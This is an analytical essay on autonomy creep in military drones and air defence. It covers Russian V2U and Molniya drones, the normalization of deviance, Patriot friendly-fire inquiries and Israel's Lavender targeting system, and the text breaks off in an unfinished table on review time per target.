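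The best-known evidence from combat is a May 2025 strike on the village of Velykyi Burluk. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived. They seemed to recognise one another by colours painted on their wings. Long War Journal repeats this account but treats as unconfirmed whether the targets were civilian and whether the drones identified them on their own. CSIS, describing what appears to be the same attack, omits these caveats and writes that the drones left a planned mission after detecting the crowd.

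A person could have directed that attack, the only one that CSIS describes in detail. The V2Us that Ukraine examined around that time had a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which let a pilot watch the video and fly the drone by hand. CSIS reports that drones intercepted in June and July still had modems, but those recovered after the attack, in October and November, had no means of communication, so nobody could have steered them.

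The missing modem is the most informative detail in the wreckage of Russian drones, because an operator cannot approve the target or call off the attack during the flight if the drone has no link. Such a drone could still be flying to coordinates chosen before launch, as the early Shaheds did. But CSIS reports that the V2U also runs a trained recognition network, which makes it plausible that the later drones pick their own targets. CSIS's summary says that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. That seems about right, although Euromaidan Press still called the V2U semi-autonomous in March 2026.

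Removing the modem took the human out of the loop, even if nobody changed the targeting software. CSIS calls the removal deliberate, but the wrecks cannot show why the engineers did it. They may have wanted only to leave Ukraine with no signal to jam, which would make this a case of creep.

### Cameras on Shahed-type drones

Russia's Shahed-type drones, which it calls Geran, started with less autonomy. The Canadian Network for Strategic Analysis found no sign that the early ones had sensors or recognition software. In 2025 Ukraine shot down one that reportedly carried a camera module with a Jetson Orin processor. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, cites analysts who say the module is only for terminal guidance, like the seeker head of a missile. But a Ukrainian military official quoted by Tom's Hardware called a Shahed version with the same processor a "digital predator" that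 identifies targets on its own.

The processor does not show what the software recognises or what it does next, so it is not enough to support the official's claim. A later entry in the OECD's incident database, *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine* (2026), describes a "Geran Seeker" that recognises targets automatically and can complete an attack after the operator loses control. The database marks that summary as AI-generated. Because the summary mentions an operator, the drone may only be finishing an attack that a person began.

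### The Tyuvik exists mainly in announcements

The Tyuvik is a small, Shahed-shaped attack drone meant for use near the front. According to ISW, Russian developers first showed it in June 2024 and announced serial production in mid-May 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Develops Front-Line Mini-Shahed Drone Called Tyuvik* attributes its description of the drone to a Russian Telegram channel, which also said the drone had been tested in combat. Neither account mentions a wreck, so even the claim about parts depends on Russian sources.

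The Tyuvik's developers claim less autonomy than the phrase "AI drone" suggests. They say it can strike by itself after an operator has determined the target, and that it navigates by stored maps and image recognition. UNITED24 Media gives it a range of 30 km and a top speed of 180 km/h. If the operator chooses the target before launch, a vehicle at maximum range therefore has at least ten minutes to move away or be replaced by another.

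Announcements like this continue to appear. *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline'* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive has promised another drone with an AI-supported seeker. The article gives researchers a date for the claim but no evidence to examine yet.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest evidence that Russian software picks targets comes from the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that volunteers first built in their garages. CSIS found that all mass-produced versions had simple terminal guidance, which follows a patch of contrast without classifying it.

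On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that the drone was fully autonomous. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none in the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules containing unencrypted terrain images and code, and Ukrainian experts said they could tell from the code which objects the software had been trained to attack. The Times didn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, so the link between that drone and the modules rests on statements by Ukrainian officials.

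The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot steered the drones at the end of their flights. The terrain images are evidence only of navigation. The claim about target selection depends on the code, which is the hardest evidence for outsiders to check.

What the software selected is also debatable. According to the Ukrainian account, an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was meant to pick out a propane tank. If the station was the target, a person selected it and the software chose only where to hit, but if each tank was a target, the software performed both critical functions. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the drone fully autonomous without making this distinction.

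The drone didn't reach a tank. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a nearby building and blew up there. The three deaths therefore show the danger of sending a drone to a place full of civilians when nobody can stop it, but they don't show that the software mistook people for a target.

The Molniya was still a cheap drone, but its software did more than the terminal guidance that CSIS described. It also classified targets and handled at least part of their selection. This looks like the invented FPV drone's progress from version 1 to version 4. But Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and a test campaign suggests that somebody decided on the change. Ukraine's former defence minister says that Ukraine is running similar tests in Crimea.

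### Did the "battlefield AI revolution" arrive after June 2025?

ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale, and gave several reasons. Machine vision was unreliable, and drones that had it still needed people to tell targets apart. Both armies were turning to fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable and so cannot be jammed. Russia had no shared battlefield data system like Ukraine's Delta for training its software, and the Kremlin's attempts to control volunteer developers risked slowing their work. Ukraine was short of money and computing power.

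ISW's own report repeats Beskrestnov's estimate that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month, which is hard to reconcile with calling the drone experimental. Russia reportedly launched about 400 Lancets in September 2025, and the Lancet is not considered experimental. Either the estimate was too high or the V2U was already in wide use, whatever its software was doing.

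The assessment was soon out of date on terminal guidance. CSIS reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025 alone, with the guidance fitted as standard, though the total doesn't show how often crews used it. The worry about state control also looks mistaken in this case, because the state paid to expand production of a drone that volunteers had designed. The Institute for the Study of War was right that cables would remain attractive, and it found Russia still trying to increase production of fibre-optic drones that autumn.

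Drones that choose their own targets were still in trials in the summer of 2026, so ISW's caution on that point held up for at least another year. But ISW had assumed that Russia would first need software that could distinguish many kinds of target and avoid Russia's own drones. The Zaporizhzhia drones apparently needed to recognise little more than a propane tank, and there were no Russian troops in the city that they could hit by mistake.

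## Why does autonomy grow when nobody decides that it should?

Autonomy creep would often look like ordinary problem-solving to the people involved. A fix for jamming or a shortage of pilots can reduce human control over the weapon as a side effect, as may have happened when Russian engineers removed the V2U's modem. Several such pressures exist in Ukraine, though most of them can also lead an army to solutions that leave the pilot in charge.

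### Jamming

Jammers cut the pilot's link near the target, and terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack anyway. Crews can now fly into places where they expect to lose the link, and more attacks end with nobody able to stop them. If the defender then jams a wider area, the link may fail before the pilot has found a target. Terminal guidance can't help then, so the obvious next fix is software that picks a target itself.

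The early part of this chain is well supported. Ukrainian developers interviewed for New Geopolitics' *Ukraine's DefTech at the End of 2025* (2025) described autonomy as a workaround for electronic warfare, and one team said that 2025 took it "from trials to scaling". *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, also describes guidance modules as valuable because they keep drones effective under jamming. But it adds that AI in Ukraine still works mainly with a human in the loop, and New Geopolitics found terminal guidance "unevenly fielded" after years of heavy jamming. Jamming creates demand for automation, but the software also has to work and reach the units.

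Jamming also creates demand for better communication links. Both armies use fibre-optic drones, and a headline on NV's *Brave1 defense cluster* page reports a Ukrainian test of a jam-resistant FPV drone with a range of 25 km. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands Ukraine's Achilles drone brigade, called communications "the foundation" at a forum covered in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. He wants a replacement for the Starlink satellite network.

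Jamming is therefore a fairly good explanation for why software steers drones into marked targets, but a much weaker one for why software would choose the targets. The best evidence of software choosing targets comes from the later V2Us and the Zaporizhzhia drones, which flew without a link, and Russia may have intended both as autonomous weapons from the start.

### Too few pilots

Suppose a drone flight lasts 20 minutes and the pilot needs two of them to find and mark a target. If software flies the other 18, one pilot could in theory serve ten drones. A commander who assigns ten drones to one pilot has automated only navigation. But several drones will sometimes need the pilot at once, and the easiest remedies are to give the pilot less time for each target or let the software search for targets.

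Ukraine cites a shortage of people as one reason for automating. UNITED24 Media's *What Tech Will Define Warfare in 2026?* reports that Brave1 put AI at the centre of its 2026 strategy because the enemy is "larger in manpower and resources". Fedorenko expects the army to increasingly need AI to process battlefield information that operators can't analyse alone. Bode's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) lists supervising multiple networked systems among the demands that weaken an operator's control.

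These reasons and expectations don't include counts of how many drones a pilot handled in 2024 and in 2026. New Geopolitics also found no well-evidenced combat use of true swarms by the end of 2025. The shortage may not lead to more drones per pilot. Beginners seem to gain more from terminal guidance than experts do, so an army with good modules may be able to train pilots faster and keep one pilot for each drone.

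### Upgrades without a purchase

Ukrainian brigades often modify drones in their own laboratories because official purchasing is slow, and Russia may already have a countermeasure by the time a drone arrives. Artem Bielenkov, chief of staff of the Nemesis drone regiment, works with more than thirty small manufacturers. In UNITED24 Media's *The Strategies and Challenges That Could Decide Ukraine’s Fight in 2026*, he says his unit doesn't need "something that arrives six months late when it's already obsolete". A brigade that fits a cheap guidance module changes what its drones can do without a tender or a new product name, and the ministry may have no reason to compare the modified drones with the ones it bought.

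Free software lowers the cost further. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) report that Ukrainian makers of attack drones widely use Betaflight, an open-source flight-control program. They argue that open robotics software can also add image-based navigation, autonomous targeting or swarming to existing weapons. Their evidence that free software makes flight cheaper is better than their evidence on targeting, because Betaflight controls how a drone flies and doesn't select targets.

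Ukrainian defence companies attracted about $129 million from investors in 2025, according to KSE Institute, and the largest investments went to AI and software. Investors consider these less risky than hardware and less exposed to export restrictions. A company that sells only software has to keep finding new things for existing drones to do.

But the state is heavily involved in this market. The defence ministry licenses terminal guidance and an interceptor drone that the military developed itself, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. So units and small firms are sometimes carrying out government policy when they appear to be improvising.

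### Rivals

Useful inventions soon spread from one side to the other. Maria Berlinska, head of the Ukrainian training project Victory Drones, has said that technology at the front can change within several months and that Ukraine should forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. If both armies follow this advice, each will respond to weapons the other has only planned. Small Wars Journal says that even disputed claims can shape doctrine and procurement, so the story of Ukraine's "Terminator mode" could encourage imitation whether or not it is true.

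Rivalry also shortens the time available for a human decision. Faster Russian drones can cut the time Ukrainian mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*. Navies faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when low-flying anti-ship missiles seemed too fast for human gunners. According to Bode, designers responded by giving ship defences such as the American Phalanx fully automatic tracking and targeting. This history is strong evidence that fast attackers lead to automated defences, but poor evidence of creep, because the navies ordered automatic weapons on purpose.

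Armies copy whatever weapons hit their targets, whether or not they are autonomous. In August 2025, NV reported in a headline that Ukraine was closing the gap with Russia in fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot connected until impact. When rivals copy autonomy, the military advantage may be brief because each side soon has the same module, but the loss of control lasts longer because nobody can call off either side's drones during the final part of the flight.

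### Five small upgrades

These pressures explain why people propose upgrades, but not why the officials who approve them fail to see how much control humans have lost. One possible reason is that the officials compare each version only with the previous one.

In this invented example, a ministry scores the military benefit and civilian risk of each upgrade in points and approves the upgrade if the benefit is larger. Each upgrade lets the drone fly ten seconds longer without supervision. The area the drone can reach grows with the square of its flying time, so in this example the risk does too: 1 point for ten seconds, 4 for twenty and 25 for fifty.

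| Upgrade | Unsupervised time afterwards | Benefit | Risk that officials count | Risk actually added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keeps steering after the link fails | 10 s | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Keeps tracking through smoke | 20 s | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3. Finds the target again behind trees | 30 s | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4. Locks on from farther away | 40 s | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 5. Turns to a similar vehicle if the target has gone | 50 s | 4 | 1 | 9 |
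| All five together | 50 s | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The officials treat the current version as safe and ask how much risk another ten seconds would add. They remember that the first ten seconds added 1 point, so they approve each upgrade by weighing 4 points of benefit against 1 of risk. If someone had proposed all five upgrades at the start, the ministry would have weighed 20 points of benefit against 25 of risk and refused.

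Small steps work if officials accurately count the risk that each one adds. Here they would have stopped before the third upgrade, which adds 5 points of risk for 4 of benefit. Five upgrades that each pass an accurate test can't fail as a package. The officials' mistake also does no harm if risk grows only in proportion to time, because the package then carries just 5 points of risk. Nobody knows how risk grows for a real drone. Ten more seconds of steering towards a tank in an empty field may add almost no risk, while the ability to switch to another vehicle could be dangerous even if it took no extra time.

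### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had reset its baseline in this way before the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its boosters. NASA had known about problems with the O-rings since the late 1970s. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

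Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a five-step cycle in which engineers saw a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. What one review accepted became the standard for the next, so NASA's idea of acceptable damage loosened between 1977 and 1986 without anyone proposing to loosen it. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". It can happen without anyone cheating, and NASA staff followed every prescribed procedure, according to Astronomy, a magazine that interviewed Vaughan.

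The same pattern appeared in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after a piece of foam struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003) concluded that foam may have come off on every mission. The board applied Vaughan's term to both accidents, but Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so it is not independent support for the theory. The same volume also mentions Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy", in which information gets lost between the layers of an organisation. In an army, the ministry could easily know which software a drone runs while only the unit knows how often the link fails.

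NASA recovered the shuttle's boosters after most flights and could inspect the damaged O-rings, whereas a drone that attacks after losing its link destroys itself and sends back no video. If it hits the wrong lorry, the drone's crew may never find out. Vaughan's cycle starts when somebody notices a sign of danger, and these attacks may leave no sign that the crew can see. An army could therefore grow comfortable with unsupervised attacks faster than NASA did with damaged O-rings. Vaughan points out that a slow slide gives people more chances to intervene, but they can use those chances only if they receive some warning.

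### Practices that become norms

Another theory doesn't depend on warnings. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that norms, meaning shared standards of appropriate behaviour, can come from what armed forces repeatedly do as well as from public debate. Scholars of international relations often treat norms as products of that debate, in which campaigners argue and states negotiate rules. Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is right (human rights, for example), from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation (such as efficiency or obedience to orders).

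Bode and Huelss (2017) argue that an armed force adopts a practice because it is useful, and repetition makes it the normal way to do the job. Other forces then feel pressure to follow. By the time diplomats ask how much human control is enough, the use of existing weapons has already partly determined the answer. Bode and Huelss cite unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which undermined agreed rules through practice. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode gives the example of landmines, which armies used for decades before any convention dealt with them.

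Air defence systems are the best modern case, because 89 states operate them and many had them long before the UN talks on autonomous weapons began. Bode (2023) writes in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* that delegates at those talks have ignored, distanced themselves from or endorsed the reduced human role in existing systems, but have not scrutinised it. Bode calls the resulting norm "not intentional" and attributes it to decades of gradual practice.

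Practice clearly came before debate, but it is harder to show that practice created a norm and not just a habit. Officers who give an operator ten seconds to decide may think this is regrettable and unavoidable, not appropriate. Landmines are also mixed evidence, since decades of use didn't stop most states from banning anti-personnel mines in 1997. And militaries sometimes resist autonomy. Bode and Huelss note that the US military cancelled several autonomous programmes despite large investments, and quote an analyst who found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms".

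### Where the theories disagree

Vaughan's theory applies where a standard exists and people repeatedly depart from it. It predicts that an army's files will contain incident reports, reviews and waivers, that tolerance will grow after each uneventful use, and that newcomers will be shocked by things their colleagues no longer notice. Bode and Huelss's theory requires neither a standard nor a fault, because a weapon that works perfectly can still change what people expect of its operator. Unlike Vaughan's, their theory predicts that low expectations of operators will spread to countries that have never used the weapon, and that public definitions will change to fit weapons already in service.

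Ukraine's rules offer a possible test of these two explanations. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. Under Vaughan's process, this rule would keep its meaning while units recorded more and more exceptions, whereas Bode and Huelss would expect the meaning itself to change, perhaps until drawing an area on a map counts as verifying a target. In September 2026 the ministry said more loosely that a person decides "on use". That would fit Bode and Huelss's explanation, but one shortened sentence is very weak evidence.

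### Is it creep or policy?

Governments plan much of this growth openly. In dev.ua's *CEO Brave1 on priority developments for this year* (2026), Brave1's chief executive, Andriy Hrytsenyuk, named "closing the sky" to Russian strike drones as one of the year's most important tasks. In *Next-generation interceptors*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announces that Ukrainian drones already bring down Shahed-type drones autonomously, calls autonomy a key area of air defence and promises to scale it up. Brave1 also offers grants of up to 8 million hryvnias in more than 40 fields, including automatic guidance modules for high-speed strike systems, according to the ministry's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*.

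The United States is just as open about its plans. Bode and Huelss themselves cite a Pentagon roadmap for 2013 to 2038 that planned for weapons with ever more autonomy. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Pentagon created a single manager for unmanned systems in mid-2026. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is a four-star headquarters, which is hard to describe as a change that happened unnoticed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations.

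Those who think autonomy grows by creep can reply that officials decide on components and programmes without anyone deciding how much human judgement to give up overall. The approved mission of the new command, as Vincent quotes it, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", with no mention of human judgement. In Ukraine, UNITED24 Media finds no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

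This reply is only half right. The command's mission doesn't need to mention human judgement, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels" of it. Ukraine bans fully autonomous operation, so both governments have set an overall limit on automation. But neither appears to have decided how much a person's role may shrink before reaching that limit, such as how many seconds an operator should have or what share of attacks may end without a live link. The reply can also become impossible to refute, since a critic can always find some larger total that nobody approved.

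Ukraine's ministry openly chose to spread terminal guidance, so any creep there would come from later changes to the modules, to how often jamming leaves the software in charge, or to how many drones each pilot handles. Some US policy may even encourage creep. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wants to distribute "decisions and dollars closer to" frontline units, in Vincent's paraphrase. That policy openly lets many people make small decisions, and will make it harder for anyone in Washington to see their combined effect.

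Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether anyone decided that autonomy should grow. If planners wrote down in advance what a person should still do after the whole series of upgrades, the growth was policy, even if it came in small steps. Approval papers that compare each version only with the last one, and mention only jamming or hit rates, would suggest that nobody decided on the overall change. Dates would also help, because a ministry that authorises a function months after units began using it is following their practice.

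Usage records are less conclusive. If units under heavy jamming leave far more to the software than units with fibre-optic drones, although both have the same orders, jamming is clearly driving use, but the ministry may have bought the software for those conditions. An official rejecting a useful upgrade because the drone already spends too long without supervision would be stronger evidence of a decision about its overall autonomy. Russia's apparent withdrawal of the Lancet's automatic lock isn't evidence of such a decision, because the likely reason was that the lock missed targets.

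## When does a person who approves strikes stop deciding them?

An armed force can keep the same weapons and the rule that a person approves every attack, while that person learns less about each target and has less time to refuse. One way to tell whether the person still decides is to ask whether they would probably notice and refuse if a proposed target were wrong. If they would approve it anyway, the software and the people who set it up determine in practice what is attacked.

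Air defence crews have worked under such rules for decades, and several official inquiries have examined how they came to shoot down the wrong aircraft.

### From aiming to supervising

An air defence system uses radar to find and track an object, and its computer compares the object's speed, course and other features with stored criteria for a threat. In manual mode, a person then authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets the criteria unless a person stops it. Many systems have both modes, so a crew can move from in the loop to on the loop by changing a setting.

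*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines 28 air defence systems and analyses four that shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes each system's upgrades and automated functions and, where possible, its response time and how many targets it can handle at once. Five short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Russia's S-400 reportedly takes nine to ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. One person watching 36 engagements for ten seconds would have a little over a quarter of a second for each.

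Bode and Watts conclude that crews have gone from actively controlling these weapons to passively watching them, and that their remaining role is "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator has almost nothing to do for most of a shift, but when something unusual appears, they have seconds to work out how the software has assessed it, why, and whether that assessment is right. Bode and Watts attribute this change to a long series of software updates rather than one large step.

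The response times are weaker evidence than they look. They come from open sources such as manufacturers and the defence press, and they measure how fast a machine can fire, not how long crews usually wait. Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often control fails. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was less concerned about systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which it thought seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they attack munitions within tight limits and a person can override them. That view is reasonable for a ship firing at missiles over open sea, but less so for a battery near an airport.

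In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just attacked bases housing US troops and expected retaliation. Its air defence crews had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to Iranian officials, the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar picture.

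Nobody outside Iran knows which mode the crew was using. Bode and Watts think it was probably manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. But they also quote a description of automatic mode in which the Tor targets everything it doesn't recognise as friendly, so in that mode it could have fired at the airliner by itself. If the crew was in manual mode, a person was fully in the loop, and the software might have identified the airliner more accurately. Crews can also trust a machine too little, as when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes disregarded correct information on their displays about an Iranian airliner's flight path and shot it down in 1988.

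### How the Patriot's automatic mode became normal

The Patriot, an American air defence system, had an automatic mode when the US Army first fielded it in January 1984, but the Army's guidance to crews was not to use it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. The Patriot defends lower and much busier airspace. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. He found its software too "brittle" for that airspace, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

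In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control. The Army regarded the result as a triumph. By official figures, the Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but according to Bode and Watts, a congressional report put the share below 9%. The Army nevertheless came to rely on automatic mode, shortened its operators' training, and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

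Patriot had an automatic mode from the start. Early guidance discouraged its use, but relying on it became a habit. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that the system's main form of control changed "by degrees" as engineers added automation to deal with harder threats. The rules required "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement met even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley had warned against automatic mode in 1992 and so has some interest in presenting what happened next as predictable, but the Army's own investigators criticised many of the same things.

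### One minute to recognise a Tornado

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry that reconstructed the engagement.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their computer matched the descending jet to its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed the symbol for one flying straight at them. The battery then sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. It got no answer and fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed.

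The crew had about one minute to decide, roughly ten times as long as operators of the fastest systems get, but they had little information to base the decision on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for one type of IFF. The Tornado's own IFF equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The classification criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have had.

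The crew could have waited, and the British inquiry found that the software would then probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

It is not entirely clear what the crew's approval consisted of. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, but Hawley's 2017 account implies that Patriot units were in automatic mode at the time, in which case the crew may only have failed to stop the launch. In both versions, the crew could have prevented the attack but lacked the information and training that would have given them a reason to do so.

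### A safeguard that fired the missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that Hawley attributes to radar interference. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire once the launchers were ready. The Patriot missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. If this account is right, the officer's order caused the attack, but he had not decided to attack anything.

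US Central Command, which ran the war, described the incident differently. Its investigators found that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). As the reports came in, the operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same threat. They may have taken the reports as independent confirmation, but batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake.

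Accounts also differ on blame. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer. Both can be true if his superiors rejected the recommendation. Hawley considered the reprimand unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the inquiries blamed

Central Command attributed the mistaken downing of the Tornado to the jet's failed IFF equipment and found that the battery's crew had followed procedure and were not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, several of which concerned how the U.S. Army had programmed, connected and staffed the battery.

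The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success" because batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. But it criticised IFF's poor performance, the lack of shared information between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited a heavy missile attack rather than this war. It recommended giving operators more control. The Army's board was harsher about training, which it said emphasised "rote drills". Hawley quotes its judgement that the Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation.

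The Defense Science Board's figures also show why trust in the system seemed reasonable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, or more than 4,500 for each of the nine ballistic missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But American batteries engaged only 11 targets, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. An operator who has watched thousands of friendly flights pass safely will think of the error rate per sortie, but the rate per engagement is the one that matters when a hostile symbol appears.

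After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army also began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. These changes increased human control again, but only after three friendly airmen had died. Hawley thought the improvement was incomplete because training was not much longer and the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

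### Lavender and the Gospel

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but does not launch missiles. People decide whether to attack each target, usually with more time than a Patriot crew has, but that time can shrink to seconds if the software proposes many targets.

Israel's military began using such software on a large scale in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. One program, the Gospel, helps it produce targets. An intelligence source quoted by Common Dreams said analysts once created 50 targets a year in Gaza and could now produce 100 in a day, with "no time to delve deep into the target". That is 730 times the old rate, although it compares a good day with a yearly average. By early November, the military had identified more than 12,000 targets, according to a press report republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report exposes the role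 of AI in Israel's targeting of civilians*. By mid-December, it had struck more than 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said AI helped select many of them and reduced civilian casualties. Neither total shows how many targets came from the Gospel.

Lavender, the other well-known program, marks people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the copy in the AI Incident Database, the military relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers did not have to check why the software had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence. In Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source says that reviewers often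 served only as a "rubber stamp", and describes spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Ednews' *Interesting revelation*, a repost of the Guardian's report on the same interviews, quotes the same officer as having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The officers described strong pressure to find targets, though not a fixed quota. "They were always pressuring us", one said, according to Ynetnews. The military had approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample of its results and finding them 90% accurate. If that means nine in ten of the people it marked belonged to an armed group, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 who didn't. Checking that a target is male can catch only the errors in which the person marked is a woman.

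The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for every strike.

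The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but less directly about how people used it. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what happened in practice. An analyst can formally verify a target in 20 seconds, and a commander can accept that check as an independent examination. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, also notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

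The 20-second figure comes from one officer, and much of the press coverage repeats Abraham's interviews, so wide reporting of the figure doesn't make it more certain. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) separately argues that four digital tools used by Israel in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel has used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully assess the reports without access to the systems. The officers' testimony is good evidence that some reviewers gave very little attention to some targets, but much weaker evidence about the average review.

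### How much time does each proposal get?

The time available for each decision is easy to calculate:

**time per decision = reviewers × minutes each can spend ÷ proposed targets**

Suppose a headquarters has six reviewers who each spend eight hours a day checking proposals, for a total of 2,880 minutes. Suppose also that one proposal in ten is wrong, and that reviewers notice a smaller share of the errors as they hurry. The number of reviewers, their hours, the accuracy of the software and the rule that a person approves every target stay the same.

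| Proposals per day | Time for each | Wrong proposals | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
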